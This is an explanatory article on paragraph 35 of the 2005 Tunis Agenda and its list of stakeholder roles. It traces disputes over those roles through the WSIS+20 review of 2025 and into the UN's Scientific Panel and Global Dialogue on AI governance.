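# Paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda and the division of stakeholder roles in AI governance

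## What paragraph 35 says and how it was agreed in 2005

Paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda lists roles in the running of the Internet. After an opening sentence, it has one short statement each on states, the private sector, civil society, intergovernmental organizations and international organizations. Governments adopted it in November 2005 in Tunis, at the second phase of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit whose first phase was held in Geneva in December 2003. The Agenda is a political declaration and creates no legal duties, but diplomats have cited the list for twenty years in arguments over who may decide on Internet policy and who may only advise. The same argument now arises in the UN's work on artificial intelligence.

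### The quarrel over the root

Governments called the summit to discuss how poorer countries could share in the benefits of information technology. Internet governance came up only during the preparations, as Markus Kummer, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the final Geneva negotiations on the subject, recalls in Drake's *The Working Group on Internet Governance* (2016), a collection of participants' accounts. It arose because of the special position of the United States.

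The domain name system turns names such as un.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Its root zone file is the master list of endings such as .com and .br. A private non-profit organization, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), had managed the system since 1998. In 2005 every change to the root zone file still needed the approval of the US Department of Commerce, as Kleinwächter (2025), a scholar who took part in the talks, explains. Some countries thought this violated the sovereign equality of states and wanted an intergovernmental council, while others wanted to keep the system under private management.

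By the autumn of 2003 the draft text contained five mutually exclusive proposals. According to Kummer, one camp held that the existing arrangements worked and needed no change. The other saw the matter as one of national sovereignty and wanted a public policy mechanism with UN legitimacy. Negotiators could not settle this in Geneva, but they agreed on some principles and asked the UN Secretary-General to set up the Working Group on Internet Governance (WGIG) to prepare for Tunis. At the request of some member states, Kummer sent everyone who was not in a government delegation out of the room, including the president of ICANN. The companies and civil society groups whose roles the Geneva text describes were therefore absent when governments finished it.

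### The five statements

In the opening sentence of paragraph 35 of WSIS's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005), governments reaffirm that managing the Internet involves both technical and public policy issues, and that all stakeholders should take part.

The list begins with States: "Policy authority for Internet-related public policy issues is the sovereign right of States." It also gives them "rights and responsibilities" for international issues of this kind, and it gives no other group authority or rights.

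Paragraph 35 credits the private sector with "an important role" in developing the Internet, both technically and economically, and says that this should continue. It says that civil society has also played an important role, "especially at community level", and should continue to do so. Intergovernmental organizations, such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, have had and should keep "a facilitating role" in coordinating public policy issues. International organizations have an important role in technical standards "and relevant policies". The drafters did not explain how the last two groups differ, though in paragraph 52 they treat intergovernmental organizations as one kind of international organization.

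Apart from the statement on states, each statement describes what a group has done and should continue to do. A company or a campaign group could hardly base a claim to new powers on this wording, although it doesn't forbid them to do more. The wording for civil society is the narrowest, because it describes a role "especially at community level". "Especially" does not mean "only", but the drafters attached no comparable level to companies, and by 2005 civil society members of the WGIG were already helping to write proposals for the whole world. The fourth statement also gives intergovernmental organizations a modest role. Authority belongs to states, not to the organizations they have joined, so a government that wanted the ITU to take over from the US government would find little support there.

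Paragraph 35 does not list engineers and academics as a separate group. In paragraph 36, governments recognize "the valuable contribution by the academic and technical communities within those stakeholder groups". An engineer who helps to run the Internet therefore counts as part of a company, a government or civil society. Avri Doria, who belonged to both the technical community and civil society and was a member of the WGIG, describes this in Drake's volume as less than full acceptance as a stakeholder group. It was still an advance, because the Geneva Plan of Action of 2003 had not mentioned the technical community.

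The phrase "respective roles" appears in several paragraphs around paragraph 35, but not in paragraph 35 itself. In paragraph 31, governments call for the full participation of all stakeholders "within their respective roles and responsibilities". In paragraph 33, they credit the WGIG with improving understanding of those roles. Paragraph 34 gives a working definition of Internet governance as something that governments, the private sector and civil society develop and apply "in their respective roles". The phrase appears again in paragraphs 53, 61 and 71. None of these paragraphs explains what the roles are, so readers look to the list in paragraph 35 for a definition. The phrase was linked to the list even before the Tunis Agenda. In the WGIG's *Report from the Working Group on Internet Governance* (2005), one principle for any future oversight body includes the words "within their respective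 roles", with a footnote to the Geneva version of the list, which doesn't contain the phrase either. In a comment on a draft for the UN's 20-year review of the summit, Technicalities (2025) proposed a sentence under which the respective roles would build on "those as set out in paragraph 35".

### Where the wording came from, and what Tunis left out

The Tunis summit took the list from paragraph 49 of the Geneva Declaration of Principles, adopted two years earlier and reproduced in WSIS's *Report of the Geneva Phase of the World Summit* (2004). The drafters put "We reaffirm that" at the front and added some commas, but otherwise left the opening sentence and the five statements unchanged.

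West Asian governments used the language of sovereign right earlier, at a regional meeting in Beirut in February 2003. They declared that national domain names and the assignment of Internet addresses "should be the sovereign right of countries" (quoted by Kleinwächter in Drake's volume). The Geneva claim is much broader because it covers every public policy issue related to the Internet.

The Geneva documents contain a second, less famous list of roles. Paragraph 3 of the Geneva Plan of Action gives governments "a leading role" in national strategies for information technology, and gives companies and civil society "an important consultative role". This list explicitly ranks governments first, but it concerns national planning. In the Tunis Commitment, the shorter political statement that accompanied the Agenda, governments took up this list as well and also acknowledged their own "key role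 and responsibilities" in the WSIS process.

Between the two summits, the WGIG had to work out a common understanding of the roles. Its 40 members came from governments, the private sector and civil society, and took part as equals and in a personal capacity. It listed fifteen roles for governments, eight for the private sector and fourteen for civil society. Treaty-making and oversight appear only under governments. Much of the rest overlaps, with work on technologies and standards, best practices and capacity-building appearing under all three. The private sector's roles also include taking part in "national and international policy development", and civil society's include "engaging in policy processes".

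Almost none of this reached the Tunis Agenda. Governments took note of the WGIG's report and copied its definition of Internet governance word for word, but replaced its longer lists with the Geneva list. They left out the policy roles of companies and civil society. They also dropped the explanation attached to the definition, which said that each group's role and participation would vary by issue and would "in some cases" overlap.

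The loss should not be overstated. Drake, a member of the WGIG, writes that the group's discussion of roles was not very probing and that the result did not substantially improve on the Geneva list, because it still listed public policymaking under governments alone. He adds that the group could not have agreed on anything bolder, and that governments might have rejected a bolder report.

### The bargain around the list

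The WGIG could not agree on who should oversee the domain name system and offered four models. Three included a new council, led by governments, that would take over the role of the United States, with companies and civil society as advisers or observers. The other had no new oversight body.

This question nearly caused the Tunis summit to fail. WSIS's *Report of the Resumed Session of the Third Meeting* (2006), the official record of the last three days of negotiation, shows that negotiators handled the list of stakeholder roles and the institutional settlement in separate papers. The first, a WSIS draft of 15 November 2005, contains paragraphs 29 to 54, including the list as the summit adopted it. The second covered the institutions, on which nine delegations and regional groups had submitted rival proposals. Negotiators went through the second paper six times but needed side consultations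 on only three paragraphs of the first, which suggests that the old Geneva list was not the main point of dispute.

David Hendon, a British official who negotiated for the European Union, describes in Drake's volume how the deadlock broke. Two days before the opening, he concluded that the sides could agree only on language that no country "owned" and that different people could interpret flexibly. He came up with the term "enhanced cooperation". The United States and Brazil, which spoke informally for the opposing group, indicated they might accept his text. After many changes, the negotiators agreed late on 15 November, the evening before the summit, and both sides claimed to have won.

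Both sides could cite parts of the Tunis Agenda in their favour. In paragraph 55, governments recognize that the existing arrangements "have worked effectively", with the private sector taking the lead in day-to-day operations. This favoured the United States and the defenders of ICANN, as did the absence of any new council from the text. Paragraphs 68 to 71 favoured the critics. In them, governments declare that they should all have the same role and responsibility when it comes to governing the Internet internationally, and that they should develop public policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". Enhanced cooperation is to enable them to carry out that role. The UN Secretary-General was to start the process by the end of March 2006, though governments never agreed on what it required. The organizations that perform essential tasks for the Internet were to help create conditions for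 public policy principles and report on their performance every year.

Paragraph 69 excludes "day-to-day technical and operational matters" from enhanced cooperation. It is also the only place in the Agenda's chapter on Internet governance where the words "on an equal footing" occur. It refers to enabling "governments, on an equal footing, to carry out their roles and responsibilities". This means equality among governments, directed against the privileged position of the United States, and does not extend to companies or civil society. The WGIG had used the expression differently when it recommended a forum in which all stakeholders would meet on an equal footing.

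Governments did create that forum, but they left out the expression. Under paragraphs 72 to 77, the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) discusses public policy issues, brings different bodies together and may make recommendations "where appropriate". It has "no oversight function", its process is non-binding, and it takes no part in technical operations. The IGF has been permanent since 2025.

The IGF was to be both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder", two words that the camps used against each other. In a multilateral process, governments negotiate and decide with one another. In a multistakeholder process, governments, companies, civil society and technical experts all take part, with no fixed rule for how much each may decide. Kummer notes that before the WGIG, people rarely used "multistakeholder" about the Internet and spoke instead of private sector leadership. The Tunis negotiators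 used both words. Paragraph 29 calls for international management of the Internet to be "multilateral, transparent and democratic", while paragraph 37 calls for a multistakeholder approach "as far as possible, at all levels".

### A ranking or a division of labour

The list permits two readings, and both already had supporters inside the WGIG. Some took it as a ranking with states on top. According to Kleinwächter's chapter in Drake's volume, government members inserted "in their respective roles" into the definition of Internet governance with the Geneva list in mind, to protect their special status in public policy. They also rejected an amendment under which all groups would work together "on equal footing" and blocked a paragraph on how the groups should interact.

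One of the four models in the WGIG report shows how a ranking could work in practice. It proposed institutions based on phrases from the Geneva list. A council of governments would handle "international Internet-related public policy issues", and a private-sector-led successor to ICANN would handle the Internet's development in the "technical and economic fields", under a committee appointed by the council. Civil society would not have led any of these bodies. The Tunis summit did not adopt the model, but the ITU later followed similar reasoning. In a resolution that refers to the sovereign right of states, it limited its working group on international Internet policy to member states and left other stakeholders to open consultations.

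On the other reading, the list describes a division of labour that changes with the issue. Paragraph 52 of the Tunis Agenda is good evidence for this, because in it governments urge international organizations to let all stakeholders "participate in policy decision-making". Kleinwächter also points out that the word "shared" in the definition applies to decision-making procedures as well as principles and rules. He takes "respective roles" as an invitation to each group to bring its own expertise. Drake considers the phrase "logically extraneous" but necessary for the WGIG to reach agreement.

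The wording of paragraph 35 better supports reading it as a ranking, since it gives authority only to states. The flexible reading relies on neighbouring paragraphs and on an explanation that governments chose not to copy into the Agenda. But states have authority only over "public policy", and the drafters never defined its limits. Paragraph 58 counts critical Internet resources among the public policy issues, and the exclusion in paragraph 69 covers only technical matters "that do not impact on international public policy issues". A government can call a change to the root zone file a matter of policy and an engineer can call it maintenance, and the list of roles in paragraph 35 can support either description.

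## The dispute over the roles from 2006 to the WSIS+20 review

### How enhanced cooperation stalled

Governments had promised "enhanced cooperation" at Tunis without defining it, and they soon disagreed about what it meant. Critics of the American position wanted a new forum where governments would decide Internet policy together. Defenders of the existing arrangements replied that ICANN, the ITU and similar bodies only needed to work together better.

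In 2011 India asked the General Assembly to create a UN Committee for Internet-Related Policies with fifty member states, but too few governments supported the proposal. Governments would have made the decisions, advised by separate groups for civil society, companies, international organizations, and the technical and academic community. This closely followed the paragraph 35 list, except that the technical and academic community would have gained its own group.

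The UN's Commission on Science and Technology for Development then set up two working groups on enhanced cooperation, with members from governments, companies, civil society and the technical community. The first met in 2013 and 2014. At the summit's ten-year review in 2015, governments recorded divergent views on the process, as the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open Internet, recalls in its comments on the twenty-year review. The governments also asked for the second group, which met from 2016 to 2018, to recommend how to take enhanced cooperation further. Neither group agreed on recommendations, mainly because the members could not settle whether governments needed a new body. Kleinwächter writes in CircleID's *WSIS+20* (2025) that talk of an intergovernmental body has led only to the groups' two "controversial reports".

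The US government gave up its power to approve changes to the root zone file in October 2016, which removed the original grievance, but the demand for enhanced cooperation continued. In *General Comments by the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq* (2025), the G77, a coalition of developing countries that usually speaks together with China, called enhanced cooperation "unfinished business". The G77 also wanted to formalize it as structured collaboration on public policy, according to *G77 and China outline priorities for WSIS+20 review*, a summary by the civil society project CADE. The dispute therefore cannot have been only about the US government's privileged role. Russia and some developing countries also dislike having private bodies run the Internet's critical resources from day to day.

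The Internet Society replies that enhanced cooperation has worked best from the bottom up, for example in the many national and regional versions of the IGF. This hardly addresses the complaint, because enhanced cooperation under paragraph 69 was meant to let governments carry out their own role in international policy, and they make no decisions in a national discussion forum.

### Who should have a say in policy

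Opponents of the list object that it reserves policy for states even though the Internet crosses national borders. Milton Mueller, an American scholar who took part in WSIS on the civil society side, has argued that each government answers at most to the people in its own territory, so a meeting of governments does not answer to Internet users as a whole. He also doubts that anyone can separate policy from technical work cleanly enough to give each to a different group. Civil society groups also object to the words "especially at community level", since much of their work concerns international rules. Doria pointed out that the list has no separate category for engineers, who have to fit into the others.

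Other civil society authors defend reserved roles. Parminder Jeet Singh of IT for Change, an Indian organization, opposed Doria's position when both were members of the 2013 working group. Singh and the Just Net Coalition, an alliance of civil society groups founded in 2014, argue that public policy belongs to the people's representatives because only they are accountable to the whole public. In their view, if companies take part in policy decisions on an equal footing with governments, the largest companies gain a say in law without a mandate from voters.

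Critics of the list reply that many governments at the UN have never faced a free election, and that parliaments do little to supervise the diplomats who negotiate these texts. Singh's side answers that governments should become more democratic rather than share their powers with business.

The argument from accountability is strong where the outcome is binding law, but weaker for standards, advice and discussion, which bind nobody. The list does not make this distinction and gives states authority over all "Internet-related public policy issues". It also does little to restrain companies, since it gives them a role but no duties. In a marked-up *Zero Draft* (2025) of the outcome of the twenty-year review, the G77 proposed a new paragraph on "the accountability and responsibilities of big technology companies", apparently to fill this gap.

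Events in December 2025 gave Singh's worry some support. Kleinwächter reports that when the United States threatened to withdraw its backing from the review, leading American technology organizations wrote to ask the State Department to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach. They evidently think the approach serves them. But many civil society groups that distrust these companies also want to keep it, because it gives them a place in discussions that governments could otherwise hold alone.

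### NETmundial and flexible roles

In April 2014, after revelations of mass surveillance by the United States, Brazil sought a compromise by hosting NETmundial, a meeting in São Paulo where governments, companies, civil society and engineers drafted a common statement. They kept the phrase "respective roles" but asked readers to interpret it "in a flexible manner with reference to the issue under discussion". Under this reading, governments might lead on cybercrime law and engineers on routing protocols, and no group would permanently rank above the others.

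The idea resembles the explanation that the WGIG attached to its definition in 2005 and that governments left out at Tunis. It has the same weakness as the list, because someone must still decide what kind of issue is under discussion. The participants listed the roles of stakeholders and the meaning of "equal footing" among the points for further discussion. The statement was non-binding, and Russia, Cuba and India did not endorse it.

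A second meeting, NETmundial+10, followed in São Paulo in April 2024. Its participants focused less on who has which role and more on how to run a fair process. One of their guidelines is that organizers should take account of differences in power among participants. This addresses Singh's concern about large companies more directly than a fixed list of roles does. Kleinwächter values the guidelines as a criterion for measuring how multistakeholder a process with that label really is.

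### Drafting the twenty-year review

The UN ambassadors of Kenya and Albania led the twenty-year review, known as WSIS+20, as co-facilitators. They published the UN General Assembly's *Zero Draft* (2025) on 29 August 2025, according to Afnic, the French domain name registry. Governments and others submitted more than 100 written comments. The co-facilitators then issued a first revision, Rev1, on 7 November and a second, Rev2, on 3 December.

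Up to this point anyone could comment. On 9 December governments began the final negotiations at UN headquarters and excluded everyone else, much as they had in Geneva in 2003. Even the Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, which was supposed to link governments with other participants, could not send a silent observer. Kleinwächter describes the process as two separate workstreams because few governments had joined the earlier consultations with stakeholders.

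By 11 December most of the 127 paragraphs were in dispute. The co-facilitators circulated *WSIS+20 Rev3* (2025) under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless someone objects before a deadline. A handful of governments objected to a total of 55 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the document. Rev4, dated 13 December, also failed. The President of the General Assembly then worked out a final version overnight. Governments adopted it by consensus on 17 December as resolution 80/173, the UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025).

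The table compares the closing chapters of these six versions, on Internet governance and on the WSIS framework.

| Version | Paragraphs with the "respective roles" phrase | Cites paragraph 35? | New dialogue for governments in the IGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft, 29 August | 103, 104 (twice), 111 | Yes, in 104 | None |
| Rev1, 7 November | 86, 87, 94, 103 | No | None |
| Rev2, 3 December | 88, 89, 96, 105 | No | None |
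| Rev3, 11 December | 88, 91, 95, 104 | No | Consider a "segment" for dialogue between governments and other groups |
| Rev4, 13 December | 88, 91, 95, 105 | No | Work on a "segment" for dialogue among governments, open to all |
| Resolution 80/173, 17 December | 88, 91, 95, 105 | No | Work on a "dialogue among Governments" with all stakeholders taking part |

The position of the phrase and, above all, its definition changed between versions, but its frequency did not. It occurs four times in every version, and nowhere else in the Zero Draft or the resolution, so counting it does not show that either side won.

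In paragraph 104 of the Zero Draft, governments would have reaffirmed that managing the Internet should involve everyone. The paragraph also added "as set out in paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda" to the phrase "respective roles". This tied the roles to the list in paragraph 35, which gives policy authority to states, so readers could no longer treat them as open. But paragraph 104 ended by rejecting "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures", and GDRC (2025), a civil society coalition for digital rights that feared state control, praised it for this sentence in its comments.

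By Rev1, the co-facilitators had replaced both clauses with language from the Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. That language, which describes Internet governance as "global and multi-stakeholder in nature", appears in paragraph 91 of the resolution. The G77 had insisted in October that governance must be "multilateral" and that policy authority "rests with States". The Zero Draft had called Internet governance multilateral, but the resolution does not, and it does not mention policy authority.

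The list of roles still stands, because governments reaffirm the whole Tunis Agenda in paragraph 2. In paragraph 91 they agree that Internet governance should continue to follow the provisions of the Geneva and Tunis summits, "including in relation to enhanced cooperation". A government can therefore invoke paragraph 35, but it must itself argue the connection.

Brazil and the Holy See proposed changes to a different part of the text, paragraph 3, which praises cooperation among governments, companies, civil society, international organizations, and the technical and academic communities. In the Zero Draft, this paragraph lacked the "respective roles" phrase. APC's *Joint CS input on WSIS*, a set of civil society comments, shows that the counterpart paragraph in a draft of the ten-year review had included it. Brazil's edits to the *Zero Draft* would have inserted "in accordance with respective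 roles and responsibilities", and the Holy See's edits would have inserted a near-identical phrase. The G77's marked-up draft went much further and ranked governments above the other groups, referring to cooperation by "Governments, supported by the private sector", civil society and the rest.

None of these changes reached the adopted paragraph 3. In Rev1, however, the co-facilitators added the phrase to a similar passage, now paragraph 105, on how governments and others had carried out the summit's decisions. This may have been a consolation for those who lost the argument over paragraph 3, but the drafts do not show who asked for it.

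A delegation could ask for the phrase without wanting a ranking. Brazil had hosted both NETmundial meetings, and the first kept the phrase but asked for it to be read flexibly. The Holy See may have just wanted continuity, since elsewhere in its edits it restored a passage from the ten-year review word for word. The G77 much more clearly wanted a ranking, judging by its wording.

The technical community received more recognition than in 2005, as paragraphs 3, 91 and 105 name it separately from companies and civil society. In *WSIS+20 Consultations with Stakeholders and Member States* (2025), ICANN had welcomed the technical community's recognition in Rev1 as "a distinct member of the stakeholder community". But paragraph 88 repeats the Tunis definition of Internet governance, which lists only governments, the private sector and civil society.

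Rev1 also added a reference to the NETmundial+10 guidelines. In paragraph 94 of the resolution, governments "take note" of them, which in UN usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval. Kleinwächter nevertheless thinks the multistakeholder approach emerged stronger. He counts 51 uses of "multistakeholder" and "stakeholders" in the resolution, against 19 in the ten-year review and 22 in the Tunis Agenda. The resolution is longer than the ten-year text, but not by enough to explain the increase. Mentioning stakeholders more often does not guarantee their participation, however, and governments had just kept them out of the room.

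Few delegations were content when the WSIS+20 outcome document was adopted. The G77 regretted that governments had gained no greater role in Internet governance, and Iran regretted the lack of a strong paragraph on enhanced cooperation. Russia complained about the role given to the UN human rights chief. The European Union had argued for inclusive multistakeholder processes and against centralized state control, according to Digital Watch's *Morning session*, a summary of the meeting. The United States spoke last. It expressed reservations about international standards for Internet governance and distanced itself from various provisions, as Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* records, but it did not ask for a vote. It also promised to keep supporting the multistakeholder approach, so its objections do not align it with the G77.

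### Governments inside the IGF

Nobody opposed making the IGF permanent. Its mandate had been temporary since 2005, and the General Assembly had renewed it twice. In paragraph 99, governments made it a permanent forum of the United Nations with a secretariat in the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs. They did not settle how to fund it. Rev2 and Rev3 had mentioned a mix of core UN funds and voluntary contributions, but in the resolution governments only asked the Secretary-General for a proposal.

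The hard question was what governments would do in the IGF. Some, including Russia and several developing countries, wanted a governmental track with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. Kleinwächter calls this an attempt to bring enhanced cooperation into the IGF "via a backdoor". CADE's *UN member states adopt WSIS+20 outcome document* confirms that some states saw the track as a way to fulfil the Tunis promise. It would have given governments a place inside an existing body, after twenty years in which no new one had been created.

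Opponents feared that the IGF would lose its multistakeholder character. If governments negotiated recommendations among themselves, the other participants could only watch, and the forum would reproduce the division of roles that critics see in paragraph 35. The IGF already has a separate track for members of parliament, but a government session would have differed in having a mandate to negotiate.

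The idea of a government dialogue at the IGF entered the drafts only in the last week, after governments had closed the talks, and the wording changed twice within six days. In Rev3, the IGF was only to consider a segment in which governments would talk with the other groups. In Rev4, governments would talk with one another and the other groups could join in. The final paragraph 101 drops the word "segment", which suggests a fixed part of the programme, and calls on the IGF to broaden participation by setting up "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders".

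This sentence does not give governments the power to negotiate recommendations, which advocates of a track had wanted. It does request a dialogue defined by its governmental members, which the IGF had not had before. The text does not specify whether other participants may speak on the same terms or only comment. *WSIS+20* (2025), an analysis by the digital rights organization Global Partners Digital, concludes that whether the dialogue amounts to more than the existing parliamentary track will depend on how it works in practice.

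## Who gets which role in the UN's work on AI, 2024 to 2026

### The phrase in the UN's texts on AI

Months before diplomats argued over a governmental dialogue in the IGF, governments had agreed on a similar arrangement for AI in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, which called for two new bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments and other stakeholders. The table shows which of the UN's main texts on AI from 2024 to 2026 contain the phrase "respective roles".

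| Text | "Respective roles" phrase | Wording on participants |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution 78/265, March 2024 | Yes, in paragraph 3 | Encourages member states, invites others |
| Resolution 78/311, July 2024 | No | "respective mandates and resources" |
| Global Digital Compact, first revision, 2024 | Yes, in a general principle | Adds "functions and competencies" |
| Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | No | "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" |
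| Resolution 80/173 (WSIS+20), AI paragraphs 84 to 87, December 2025 | No | "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" |

The United States proposed resolution 78/265, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, according to *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024). The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), without a vote. Under paragraph 3, member states, companies, civil society, the media, researchers, engineers and individuals are all to "develop and support regulatory and governance approaches and frameworks" for AI, "within their respective roles and responsibilities".

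The preamble recalls the Tunis Agenda and the Geneva Declaration of Principles, the two documents that contain the list of roles, so a government could argue that the list defines the roles in paragraph 3. The link is weak, however, because the preamble recalls more than a dozen documents and paragraph 3 refers to none of them. Paragraph 3 also fits the list badly, because it invites companies to help develop regulatory approaches, whereas the list gives them a part in technical and economic development.

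The verbs still imply some ranking. Governments "encourage" or "call upon" member states to act, but usually only "invite" other stakeholders. Governments also tell companies more about how to behave than they did in Tunis. In paragraph 9 they encourage the private sector to obey the applicable law and follow the UN's guiding principles on business and human rights, while the paragraph 35 list includes no such guidance.

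China proposed the second resolution, 78/311, on helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment to build and use AI. It had over 140 sponsors and American support, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) repeats the WSIS vision of a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented information society", but not the phrase about roles. The closest wording is "within their respective mandates and resources", which limits organizations to what they are authorized to do and can pay for. Paragraph 8 encourages governments, companies, civil society and researchers in a single list.

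In 2024 the American text included the phrase and the Chinese text did not, which is the reverse of what one would expect if the phrase were simply code for state control. The subject may explain part of the difference, since the Chinese text was about training and equipment, where there is less need to settle who regulates.

Negotiators of the Global Digital Compact put the phrase "respective roles and responsibilities" into a principle covering all digital cooperation, including AI. The first revision, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, ties each group's part to those roles and responsibilities, but also to its functions, competencies and particular perspective. The additions favour the flexible reading, because a group's competence depends on the subject.

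For the Global Dialogue, governments chose a different formula, "involving Governments and all relevant stakeholders". It appears in resolution 79/325, which set up both bodies, and again in paragraph 87 of the WSIS+20 outcome, which follows the earlier texts on AI. Paragraph 88 opens the chapter on Internet governance and contains the phrase from the Tunis Agenda. The difference probably arose because UN negotiators like to copy language that everyone has already accepted. The missing phrase is therefore weak evidence that governments meant to give other groups a freer role in AI than in the Internet. The procedures in resolution 79/325 are a better guide to who may do what.

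### Who picks the Scientific Panel

Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General issues an open call for candidates for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and recommends a list of 40. The General Assembly, in which only states vote, then appoints them for three years. The Secretary-General must give "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments, but can also recommend people without their government's support. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests.

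UN Secretary-General António Guterres says in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that more than 2,600 people were considered for the first Panel. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed them. The 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organizations, writes Leila Minkara of the UN Information Center in Washington. They serve in a personal capacity, so a member who works for a company does not represent it.

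The WGIG of 2005 was the same size, but governments had given it the more contested work of defining Internet governance and reaching a common understanding of each group's role. The Scientific Panel must write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report each year that summarizes existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It presents the report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs answer to the General Assembly in discussions up to twice a year. Experts from outside government thus have a strong role in establishing the facts but no mandate to recommend what governments should do about them. Like the Global Dialogue, the Panel may not deal with military AI.

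### The vote of February 2026

Governments adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote in August 2025, but the United States requested a vote when the list of Panel members came before the General Assembly on 12 February 2026. The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and 2 abstentions, according to *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The UN's report of the meeting lists Ukraine and Tunisia as abstaining, though some accounts count Ukraine as a third vote against. About 70 of the UN's 193 members did not vote at all.

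Ukraine objected only to the expert nominated by Russia. Its representative said that the expert had close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and might have a conflict of interest. Ukraine otherwise supported the Panel and had joined a European Union statement welcoming it.

The US representative went much further. "With sovereignty in mind", she called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. This is hard to sustain as a description of the Panel, which can't regulate anything and isn't even allowed to prescribe policy. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what could follow, because governments will use the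 Panel's reports in talks on international AI governance.

This was also a sharp change of position for the United States. Less than two years earlier, it had sponsored resolution 78/265, in which governments acknowledged that the UN system "uniquely contributes to reaching global consensus" on safe and trustworthy AI.

The Tunis list settles little, because governments can cite sovereignty for opposing positions. The G77 cites the sovereign right of states over public policy when it asks for a larger role for governments in international bodies. The United States cited sovereignty to keep an international body out of AI governance. Both positions are compatible with the first statement in paragraph 35, which gives policy authority to states but doesn't require them to exercise it jointly.

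The alliances had also changed since the Internet dispute, when the European Union and the United States usually defended the existing arrangements against the G77. The European Union and the G77 were on the same side over the Panel, although they wanted different things from it. The European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, called for "comprehensive international frameworks" that would guarantee developing countries a fair part in AI governance. The *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) also recalled the group's demand for a transparent and merit-based selection with regional diversity. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". The United Kingdom urged the Panel's members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

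### What the Global Dialogue can decide

The UN General Assembly gave the Global Dialogue up to two days a year, alongside an existing UN event and alternating between Geneva and New York. Each meeting has a plenary open to all stakeholder groups, a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report and thematic discussions. Governments did not settle how speaking time is divided, how organizations gain entry or how the meetings are funded. The secretariat must work within existing resources, and the resolution encourages states, companies and foundations to pay travel costs for participants from developing countries. For a small organization far from Geneva, this travel funding may matter more than any wording about roles.

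The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and write a summary. Two states, Estonia and El Salvador, co-chaired the first meeting, although the resolution does not strictly require the co-chairs to be states.

The summary is the only regular product, and nobody has to agree to it. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, however, are to consult governments, which should agree on "common understandings" about the most important areas of international AI governance. These consultations must take into account the earlier summaries and "contributions from other stakeholders", but only governments agree on the text that goes forward.

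This division resembles both the ranking that critics see in paragraph 35 and the Tunis promise that governments would develop policy "in consultation with all stakeholders". It does not reuse the wording of the paragraph 35 list, and resolution 79/325 does not refer to the Tunis Agenda. In practice, the division gives governments something close to the negotiating track that Russia and several developing countries had sought in the IGF. But the text will not be binding and will serve only as a contribution to a later review.

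The Dialogue formally launched on 25 September 2025, during the General Assembly's high-level week (IISD, *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*). Its first full meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI for Good summit. That week, the summit and the WSIS Forum, a yearly conference on the follow-up to the 2003 and 2005 meetings, drew over 12,000 participants from 177 countries, according to ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). Because the figure covers a trade show as well as policy sessions, readers can infer little from it about who had a say in the Dialogue.

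Civil society groups could use the neighbouring events to raise their own subjects. *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum* (2026), by the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), describes the network's participation in the Forum from 6 to 9 July. One session covered indicators of gender equality in AI governance. The Forum overlapped with the Dialogue, which suited organizations that could send several people but meant that a single delegate had to choose between the two.

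*UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a digest by the UN's technology office (ODET), summarizes four areas of "emerging convergence" that the co-chairs reported. Participants saw promise in AI for development if its benefits are weighed against its risks. They agreed that gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI. They wanted human rights, especially the protection of children, considered throughout the life of an AI system.

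On roles, the last area, the co-chairs wrote that "no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone" and that states and other stakeholders need to cooperate. This wording places companies next to governments as participants in governing, which the Tunis list avoids. But the co-chairs did not say who should do what, and they claimed little for the UN, calling it a "distinctive convening platform". Their text records the observations of two co-chairs and was not negotiated, so a government that rejects it has conceded nothing by attending or staying away. The United States, for example, would presumably reject a larger UN role.

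### Two venues where states decide

Governments that want a more clearly intergovernmental setting have other options, such as the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China first proposed in 2025 and which was founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Its treaty reportedly gives no role to members other than states. If so, companies and civil society would have a smaller formal role there than under the Tunis list, which says that they should continue to play an important role. The new organization also fits poorly with the list's fourth statement, which gives intergovernmental organizations only a facilitating role. But that statement concerns the Internet, and states can give an AI organization whatever powers they like.

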